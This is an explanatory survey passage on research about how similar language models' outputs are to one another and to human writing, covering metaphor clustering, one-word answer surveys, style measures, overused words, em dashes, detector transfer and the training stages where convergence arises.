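The paper's best-known example is the prompt asking for a metaphor about time. The 25 models produced 1,250 answers, and when the researchers plotted the answers' vectors in two dimensions, they saw "just two primary clusters". Answers in the larger cluster described time as a river, and those in the smaller cluster described it as a weaver. The researchers mention shared data and contamination with AI-generated text as possible reasons for the similarity, but they did not test either.

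### What a similarity of 0.8 means

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed this description. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record what the answer compared time to, instead of relying on vectors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 33 comparisons were rarer. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

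They found the same shape in answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Across 43 open models, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. There was one dominant metaphor with a long tail, and no second cluster of any size. (A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* speaks more cautiously of two visually prominent regions in the plot.)

This correction makes the agreement on a favourite idea look stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated an effective number of metaphors from the share $p_i$ of each one:

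$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor scored 1.86, where two equally common metaphors would score 2. The river accounted for 85.1% of those answers. But time is not typical of the 12 topics the researchers tried, which included love, food and the internet. Answers from the same model were more alike on time than on any other topic.

They also objected to using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Such answers differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look alike by comparison. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data by clustering the vectors and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas. The pairs found by clustering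 had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded the 0.8 threshold despite expressing different ideas. For the pairs found by labeling, the median was 0.70 and 20% exceeded the threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that an effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 times the higher baseline and 3.1 times the lower. However, that test measured repetition within single models, so the result is better evidence that a model repeats its own ideas than that different models share them.

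Jiang and colleagues also compared the models more directly by taking the 50 most similar answers to each prompt, from a pool of 1,250, and counting how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if the 50 answers were drawn at random. So the most similar answers came from several models, but the models were far from interchangeable. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

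People might favour the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared models with people and found that models' answers resembled each other far more than people's did, even after controlling for several other possible explanations.

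### One-word answers

Asking for a single word removes style from the comparison. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to answer 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", in one word, and repeated each prompt eight times. The survey began in July 2026 with 44 models and reached its present size in October. A one-word answer has no headings, hedges or closing summary, and two answers count as the same only if they match exactly, so comparing them requires no embedding model or judge.

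The models chose oak in 95% of their answers about trees and hammer in 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", even though it ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words they picked. Models that didn't give the most common answer also tended to agree on the next one. For example, mustard made up 91% of condiment answers other than ketchup.

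For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with people, using an earlier study in which American students listed as many examples as they could. The table shows the share of responses that gave the most common answer. For the students, it counts only the first example each one listed.

| Category | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (oak) | 95% | 31% |
| Occupation (doctor) | 32% | 33% |
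| Average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. The comparison is imperfect because the students were making lists and each model answered eight times, while each student counted once. When Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The difference in procedure is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

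This is good evidence that models share default choices, at least for short answers. It doesn't show that they got these choices from ChatGPT. Parikh scored each answer $a$ by how surprising it was given all the other models' answers:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c(a) + 1}{n + V}$$

Here $c(a)$ is the number of times other models gave that answer, $n$ is the total number of their answers in the category, and $V$ is the number of different answers. Each additional point means an answer is half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, with the lowest average, 1.00. Phi-4, a model with a known OpenAI teacher, had the highest, 5.30.

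Part of Phi-4's score comes from how randomly it samples. Its average fell to 3.32 when Parikh asked for the least random setting, but that was still the highest of all. In Lee and colleagues' test, Phi-4 shared more two-word phrases with GPT-4o than any other company's model did. The two studies used different prompts and comparison models, but they suggest that a student can pick up much of a teacher's phrasing without adopting the favourite answers that most models share.

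Asking for something unusual can also change the answers models share by default, but many models may still give the same one. In a trial with the original 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain question, but 44% of the answers were durian. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar when they told models to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

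### Ideas and style measured separately

A single similarity score can't show whether two models' longer answers are alike in ideas, style or both. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 separate measures, including overall meaning, vocabulary, grammar, length, lists, headings, and stock openings and closings. They applied these to 18 models, mostly small open ones, using 279 Infinity-Chat prompts and at least 30 answers from each model to every prompt. They first removed instructions about style or format from the prompts, so the layout didn't depend on such instructions.

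Before comparing models, the researchers checked what embedding similarity captures. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning and only 0.140 with those for form, which was not statistically significant. A measure based on matching each sentence in either answer to its closest match in the other had a higher correlation with the ratings for meaning, 0.606. The raters often disagreed about meaning, which limits how high these correlations could be.

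One pair consisted of two explanations of a linear graph, a row of points joined by lines. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but the raters gave them an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. One answer was much longer and full of headings, and the two definitions contradicted each other.

So the high scores in *Artificial Hivemind* show mainly that the answers shared a topic and a general approach, not that the models wrote in the same style. But style also affects embeddings. In a pilot for the one-word survey, Parikh tried an embedding measure on free-form answers, and the model Ernie 4.5 appeared to have the most unusual content. The difference came from the length and formatting of its answers. When it had to answer in one word, Ernie was in the more conventional half of the models.

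For each measure, Qiu and colleagues calculated three average distances: between answers to the same prompt from one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers to the same prompt from different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models ($D_{\text{random}}$). They combined these into one number:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

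If two models' answers are no further apart than two answers from the same model, $N$ is 1. If they are as far apart as random answers, $N$ is 0. For embedding similarity, which Qiu and colleagues turned into a distance by subtracting it from 1, the calculation is

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.91$$

and for the use of headings it is

$$N = \frac{0.507 - 0.404}{0.507 - 0.080} = \frac{0.103}{0.427} \approx 0.24$$

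The paper gives 0.905 and 0.242, calculated from unrounded distances. Headings are a yes-or-no feature, so the distance is the share of answer pairs in which only one answer has a heading. This share was 8% for pairs from the same model and 40% for pairs from different models. The table lists these and some of the other measures.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
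| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

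Qiu and colleagues had a language model check answers for stock openings, such as "Certainly!" or "That's a great question", and stock closings, such as an offer of further help or "I hope this helps". On these two measures, answers from different models were almost as far apart as random answers. Openings like "Certainly!" were among the habits that open models copied from ChatGPT in 2023, but among these newer models, whether an answer has such an opening depends a great deal on who made the model.

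The contrast in $N$ is partly built into the formula. Suppose a habit does not depend on the prompt at all. With 18 models, a random pair comes from the same model one time in 18, so

$$D_{\text{random}} = \tfrac{1}{18} D_{\text{intra}} + \tfrac{17}{18} D_{\text{inter}}$$

Putting this into the definition gives $N = -\tfrac{1}{17}$, or about −0.06, however small the difference between the models. Openings and closings probably come close to this case, since a model can greet almost any request in the same way. Meaning is at the other extreme, with $N$ pushed towards 1, because most random pairs answer different prompts, which is the undemanding baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for habits of the first kind, and use $N$ only to rank the measures.

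The distances themselves still support the contrast between style and meaning. Pairs of answers from different models were nearly five times as likely as pairs from the same model to differ in whether they had a stock opening, but only 1.7 times as far apart in overall meaning. For lists, the ratio was 2.2. This helps explain how a classifier can tell apart models whose answers have much the same content.

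### Whether models are becoming more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues studied 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave the models the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and a psychological test that involves naming unusual uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period.

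On the test of unusual uses, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the other prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep companies with many models from dominating the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period. The trend was downward every time, so it is not due to a few models.

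But Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, and this leaves the cause open. Scale the vectors to length 1, let $D_i$ be the average distance between two answers from model $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average of its answer vectors. For one prompt, the average distance between an answer from model $i$ and one from model $j$ is then exactly

$$D_{ij} = \frac{D_i + D_j}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2$$

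The first term is the variation within each model's answers, and the second is the difference between the models' typical answers. The total can fall because the typical answers become more alike, or only because each model's own answers vary less. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the total was 0.176 and the first term was 0.101, so more than half of the distance between different models' answers came from variation within each model. Separating the two terms requires more than one answer per prompt from each model.

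Qiu and colleagues had many answers from each model, so they could measure similarity within a model separately from similarity between models. They compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one release per family each year. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures, and on 17 of those it fell, meaning the answers became more alike. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those it rose, meaning the answers became less alike.

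| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | −10.0% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Number of paragraphs, relative to length | −22.3% |
| Length of the answer | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

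The first row agrees with Patel and colleagues' result. The second seems to contradict it, but the models' answers also came to differ more in length. A long answer usually contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one, which increases the sentence-by-sentence distance even if both answers make the same main points. Together, the rows are consistent with models that take the same general approach to a prompt but add different details.

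Style also changed in both directions. The models became much more alike in when they used lists and how often they started a new paragraph. Differences in their use of stock openings and closings rose by 169.0%, but a decision by one or two developers could account for much of that increase, because five models a year give only ten pairs to compare. If four models never ended with an offer of help and the fifth always did, four of the ten pairs would differ on every prompt.

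These five families are also a narrow sample. The models were mostly small, their sizes changed from one release to the next, and the comparison over time included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Patel and colleagues covered many more companies but measured no features of style. Neither study can show that distillation caused its trends. Patel and colleagues say their method can't account for distillation or for training data that the models share.

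Parikh's survey is a third source on the trend, but it covers only which answers models choose. Across six major providers, newer models tended to give more conventional one-word answers, but the overall trend was no longer significant when Parikh compared models of similar size. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models did become more conventional, as did Claude models up to Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the survey. Later Claude models partly reversed this change. For instance, when asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times, while most models said cheddar.

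## How model text as a group differs from human writing

Models can write very similarly without having a register of their own. Any writers given the same task will produce somewhat similar texts, and some human registers are narrow too. Most weather forecasts, for example, read alike whoever wrote them. *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison, so it could not show whether the models it tested were more alike than human writers.

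Showing that models share a register therefore requires comparing them with human writing on the same task, measured in the same way. At a minimum, models should be closer to one another than to people, but that alone doesn't show a shared register. The formula for splitting the distance between two models' answers also works for models and people as groups. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the mean squared distance of model texts from their average $\mu_M$, and $\sigma_H^2$ that of human texts from $\mu_H$. The average squared distance is then $2\sigma_M^2$ between two models' texts, $2\sigma_H^2$ between two people's, and $\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \|\mu_M - \mu_H\|^2$ between a model's and a person's.

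Suppose models and people have the same average style, with $\sigma_M^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_H^2 = 4$. The average squared distance is then 2 between two models, 8 between two people, and 5 between a model and a person. Models are closer to one another than to people only because they vary less. They write like an average person, and people differ more from each other than from the models. If models had a register of their own, it would appear in the last term, the distance between the two averages.

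*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Zamaraeva and colleagues compared news writing by humans and models. The human writers differed more from each other in grammar than from any of the models. Those were base models from 2023, and the results for assistants are different.

### The spread of creative answers

In the preprint *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three psychological tests of creativity to 102 people and seven models from different companies. The tests asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, a chain of associated words, and ten words as unrelated as possible. The researchers turned each list of answers into a vector and measured the cosine distance between respondents. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average distances divided by the pooled standard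 deviation, and by convention 0.8 is large.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |

The last row counts only one-word uses, which removes differences of phrasing, as the one-word survey did. The effect halved but remained large. Wenger and Kenett also told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score. This raised the distance on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

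Individually, the models were about as original as people. On the test of unusual uses, their average originality score was 0.711 and people's was 0.696. Which company made the models also mattered little. In a comparison with more objects, the average distance was 0.441 among five Llama models and 0.445 among models from different companies. Some of the crowd workers could have used a chatbot, but older data that other researchers had collected in person showed a roughly similar spread among people.

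This establishes that ideas vary less among models than among people ($\sigma_M^2 < \sigma_H^2$). Wenger and Kenett do not report distances between models and people, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models' ideas differ from human ones or are just the most common human ideas.

### Grammar

There is good evidence that model and human writing differ in grammar on average. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, film scripts and transcribed speech. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second human passage. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruct versions of two sizes of Llama 3. After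 removing refusals and unusable answers, they had 8,290 texts with a continuation from every model.

They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber assembled to compare human registers. The table lists four of the features that GPT-4o used more than people did, with invented examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling at the crowd, she sat down" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
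| "That" clause as subject | "That he left early surprised us" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalization, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "movement", "kindness" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "salt and pepper" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

These effect sizes compare passages in pairs. If the differences followed a normal curve, an effect size of 1.38 would mean that GPT-4o used participial clauses more often than the human author in about 92% of pairs.

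All four assistants, which came from two companies, used these constructions much more often than people did. The Llama base models, which had no assistant training, used them at rates much closer to the human ones. Other features differed by company. GPT-4o used words like "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while every version of Llama 3 used them less often. A classifier that used only these features to distinguish people and the six models was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same kind of model, and it mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human writing.

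Long sentences packed with nouns and participles are normal in informational writing, and scientific prose can be full of them. But the assistants kept writing this way even when they were supposed to continue a conversation or a film script. They changed register with the situation much less than people do.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a similar design but also divides the average difference between model and human passages by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive human passages. This accounts for how much human writing varies even within one text.

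*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with language models had about 50% fewer pronouns than essays they wrote themselves. Even when asked for only minimal edits to existing essays, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Human revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

### Two generations of models writing news

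Gude and colleagues compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. The 2023 group consisted of base models such as LLaMA and Falcon, and the 2025 group of assistants such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers analyzed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English.

| Writer | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
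|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Assistants, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

The assistants' paragraphs had almost no short sentences. The researchers also measured the variety of grammatical constructions, using the logarithm of the effective number that Schaeffer and colleagues calculated for metaphors. People's grammar was the most varied, followed by the base models' and then the assistants'. For types of word, which the grammar divides far more finely than "noun" or "verb", the base models were more varied than people, but the assistants had lost much of that variety. The assistants' punctuation was also less varied. GPT-4o seldom quoted anyone, and the newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements. The newspaper hardly changed between the two periods.

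The kind of training and the prompt changed along with the year, so this is not simply a trend over time. The base models just continued a text, while the assistants were told to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences. Each model is also compared with a whole newsroom, and a hundred journalists should produce more variety than one writer. But newspaper openings are a narrow register that editors make more uniform still, so it is striking that the models didn't match even that limited variety. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a separate comparison of corpora, also found that people used a larger vocabulary than models and, in particular, a greater variety of phrases.

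### Overused words

Reinhart and colleagues also found words that assistants from both companies overused. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "palpable" 95 times as often and "intricate" 119 times as often. The larger Llama 3 Instruct model used them 24, 47 and 27 times as often, respectively. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages. The base models did not share a set of overused words like this. The smaller one's most overused word was "Deborah", mainly because a single text repeated it 308 times.

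"Delve" is the most famous of these words, but its use is already past its peak. The table, from *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), shows the percentage of abstracts containing each word in journals from the publisher MDPI. The first and last years each include more than 200,000 abstracts.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
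| delve | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| pivotal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| crucial | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| underscore | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| enhance | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |

Published abstracts mix human and machine writing, and people delete words they have learned to associate with machines. In abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, "delve" and similar words began to appear less often in April 2024, soon after researchers started pointing them out on social media. Geng and Trotta argue in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that new models did not cause the decline, because their effect would have come later. Less conspicuous words, such as "significant", continued to become more common.

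The models' vocabulary later changed. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Most of the models still often used "furthermore", though GPT-5 nano did not. When asked for titles, newer models such as DeepSeek's and GPT-5 nano often used "via" and "beyond", and both words have become noticeably more common in real titles since 2025.

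Language models have continued to overuse some words, even as the particular words have changed. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) links this overuse to learning from human feedback.

### Em dashes

The em dash's reputation as a sign of model text is stronger than the evidence supports. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, once without restrictions and once with instructions to write plain prose without markdown. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of these models and for eight published human essays.

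| Writer | No restrictions | No markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People | 3.23 | – |

Five of the 12 models used the mark more than twice as often as the human average, and four used it less often than that average. Rates in the eight human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, and the highest was above every model's rate. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample has only three essays from Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten from each of the other models, but it is large enough to show that Llama and GPT-4.1 differ.

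Among OpenAI's models, em dash use grew between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and had mostly disappeared by GPT-5.4. Even when Freeburg forbade em dashes, GPT-4.1 used 3.86 per 1,000 words. Use also depends on the task, since Gude and colleagues found very few em dashes in GPT-4o's news paragraphs. Frequent em dashes are therefore characteristic of some models at certain times, and are unlikely to be a feature of all AI writing.

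Em dashes may still help detect model use in a collection of texts. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that they have become more frequent in medical preprints, and notes that most keyboards have no key for them. A sudden rise among authors who rarely used them before suggests that some of those authors may have used a model, but it cannot show which ones.

### Detectors trained on one model

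If models share a set of features that people lack, a detector trained to separate one model's text from human text should also work on models it has never seen. This may seem to conflict with the success of classifiers at telling models apart, but the two tests look at different things. Suppose that model A's average differs from the human average by $c + a$, and model B's by $c + b$, where $c$ is the shift they have in common. A detector trained on A learns to look in the direction $c + a$, and it will respond to B because of $c$. A classifier choosing between A and B uses

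$$(c + a) - (c + b) = a - b$$

in which the common shift cancels out.

As an invented example, suppose the three shifts are at right angles to one another, each is three standard deviations long, and the features are normally distributed. The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

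| Test | With a common shift | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on A, tested on A (AUROC) | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Detector trained on A, tested on B (AUROC) | 0.933 | 0.500 |
| Classifier choosing between A and B (accuracy) | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The bottom row is the same in both cases. Transfer between models gives evidence about whether they share a register, which even a perfect source classifier does not.

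Early results gave little sign of a style common to all models. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, compared how often models from several families used each part of speech. The profiles were nearly identical across LLaMA's sizes but varied considerably across Meta's older OPT models. The researchers then trained detectors on short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech. The share of machine texts that a detector caught fell by only 1 percentage point when another model from the same family wrote on an unfamiliar kind of material, but by 62 points when the text came from a different family, even on familiar material.

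Most of the models in that test were base models or models fine-tuned for short language tasks. Results for chat models look quite different. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on HC3, the collection of answers by ChatGPT and human experts that the Berkeley team had also used for its imitation models. It then tested them on five open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. One detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, achieved an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 on each model without retraining.

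The two studies used different detectors, so this is not a clean comparison of base models with assistants. Reinhart and colleagues come closer to one by testing their own detectors on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, a model and a genre that were both new to the detectors. Those trained on assistants' text did worse than before but still better than chance, while those trained on text from Llama's base models were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

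A detector that works across models from a single company is weaker evidence that model text as a group differs from human writing. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, found that detectors trained on essays by one GPT model worked well on essays by several others. The detectors used only a very general property, how predictable each essay and its sentences were to GPT-2. But all the generated essays came from OpenAI's models and could share traits specific to that company's models.

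Other tests found less transfer. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained each detector on text from one of seven models and tested it on text from the other six. They first removed section titles, lists and openings such as "Certainly!", all of which would have made the task easier. Accuracy was nearly perfect under the training conditions but dropped substantially outside them. They compared these drops with changes in 80 linguistic features. Some features, such as use of the passive, correlated strongly with the results in particular set-ups, but none explained all the results. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also reports that its detectors missed a much larger share of texts from some unseen models than from others.

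A detector's success can also depend more on how the people in its training data write than on how the model does. HC3's human answers come partly from Reddit, where people write casually, so a detector might learn to recognize careful prose of any origin. In *Detecting the Machine*, a detector based on another model, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a second set of questions and answers, whichever model had written the text. Detectors can also misclassify careful human writing. Geng and colleagues estimate that their classifiers would mistake at least 20% of real scientific abstracts for machine text.

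Assistants therefore probably do share a shift away from human writing, but few single features show it reliably. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of model-text detection in Russian, describes a test by El Attar and colleagues of 284 features on 27 models and ten kinds of text. Only measures of lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, remained stable across the models and kinds of text. This agrees with the dense, noun-heavy grammar that Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o and Llama. Lexical density is much harder to notice than "delve" or an em dash.

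## Where in training the shared habits arise

Assistants from different companies share a dense, noun-heavy grammar and a set of overused words. Base models mostly lack both, which suggests that the later stages of training produce these habits. But the base model may already have been able to write in this style, among many others, and fine-tuning may only have made it the usual one, so a habit that first appears after fine-tuning need not come from the fine-tuning data.

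At least four causes could make models from different developers write alike, and each predicts something different.

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Common teachers: developers fine-tune on answers from the same few models | Models with the same teacher become alike during SFT, even if their base models differ |
| Similar tastes: the people and models that judge answers reward the same things | Models become more alike during preference optimization, even if their fine-tuning data had nothing in common |
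| Common pretraining text written by people | Base models already favour the same answers, including base models older than ChatGPT |
| AI-written text in the pretraining data | Recent base models resemble assistants more than old ones do, especially when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant |

The causes can work together, and the stage at which a resemblance appears doesn't show which of them produced it. If two models become alike during SFT, they may have copied the same teacher, or fine-tuning may have brought out a preference both had learned from the same web pages.

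### Similarity after each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the resemblance begins in pretraining. They started with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model families because the institute publishes a copy of each model from every stage of training. Both families go through SFT, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers gave each copy the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers to each prompt, and measured the average embedding similarity among each copy's answers to the same prompt.

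| Model | After SFT | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers at one stage also tended to do so at the next, with rank correlations between 0.870 and 0.994.

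The OLMo figures fit this conclusion better than the Tülu figures. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. By that standard, the Tülu models did not repeat themselves much after SFT, and preference optimization then raised the similarity of their answers by almost 0.1. The table also omits the base models, which need special prompts to answer, so it can't show how much SFT contributed. And it measures how much each model repeats itself, not how much the models resemble each other.

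Parikh measured the resemblance between models more directly by running the one-word survey on successive stages of three open training pipelines. The answers moved most towards those of other models during SFT and changed little in later stages.

Preference optimization shows a larger effect in longer answers. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B at matching stages, using 263 prompts. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell by about a third during preference optimization, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Some of the drop during preference optimization must come from each model varying less, since the distance between two models' answers includes the variation within each model. In Fortier and colleagues' figures for the two small models, the variation within a model fell by about a quarter at the same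 stage. The two groups used different embedding models and partly different prompts, so one figure can't be subtracted exactly from the other, but a large part of the apparent convergence was probably each model settling on its own usual answer.

Their formatting did not converge in the same way. Many of the layout differences between the two models emerged during SFT. By the end of training, the models differed even more in whether they used headings, stock openings and stock closings, though their list density had become more similar. If all judges preferred the same formatting, preference optimization should have reduced these differences too.

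This evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the two are not independent. The same institute trained both, partly on answers from OpenAI's models, which also judged some of the preference data for both. Their shared reliance on OpenAI's models could therefore account for much of what Qiu and colleagues observed.

### How the fine-tuning data affects variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied three sets of models descended from the OLMo 3 7B base model. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models continued from the first Think model with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference optimization.

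The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them, ignoring the reasoning before each answer. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Models | SFT | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
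| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct models began from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and SFT on broader data restored part of it. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers. A simple calculation shows why the number of teachers could matter. Suppose teacher $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the data, and its answers to a prompt have an average $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. The variance of the whole collection around its overall average $\mu$ is

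$$\sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k \|\mu_k - \mu\|^2$$

With one teacher, the second term is zero, so a student that fits the data well varies only as much as that teacher does. Two students of the same teacher also share its average.

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the small number of teachers caused the difference after SFT, though they acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model may also have an effect. The two datasets also contained different kinds of answers. Preference optimization then nearly erased the difference, and both sets of models finished with about a third of the original variety.

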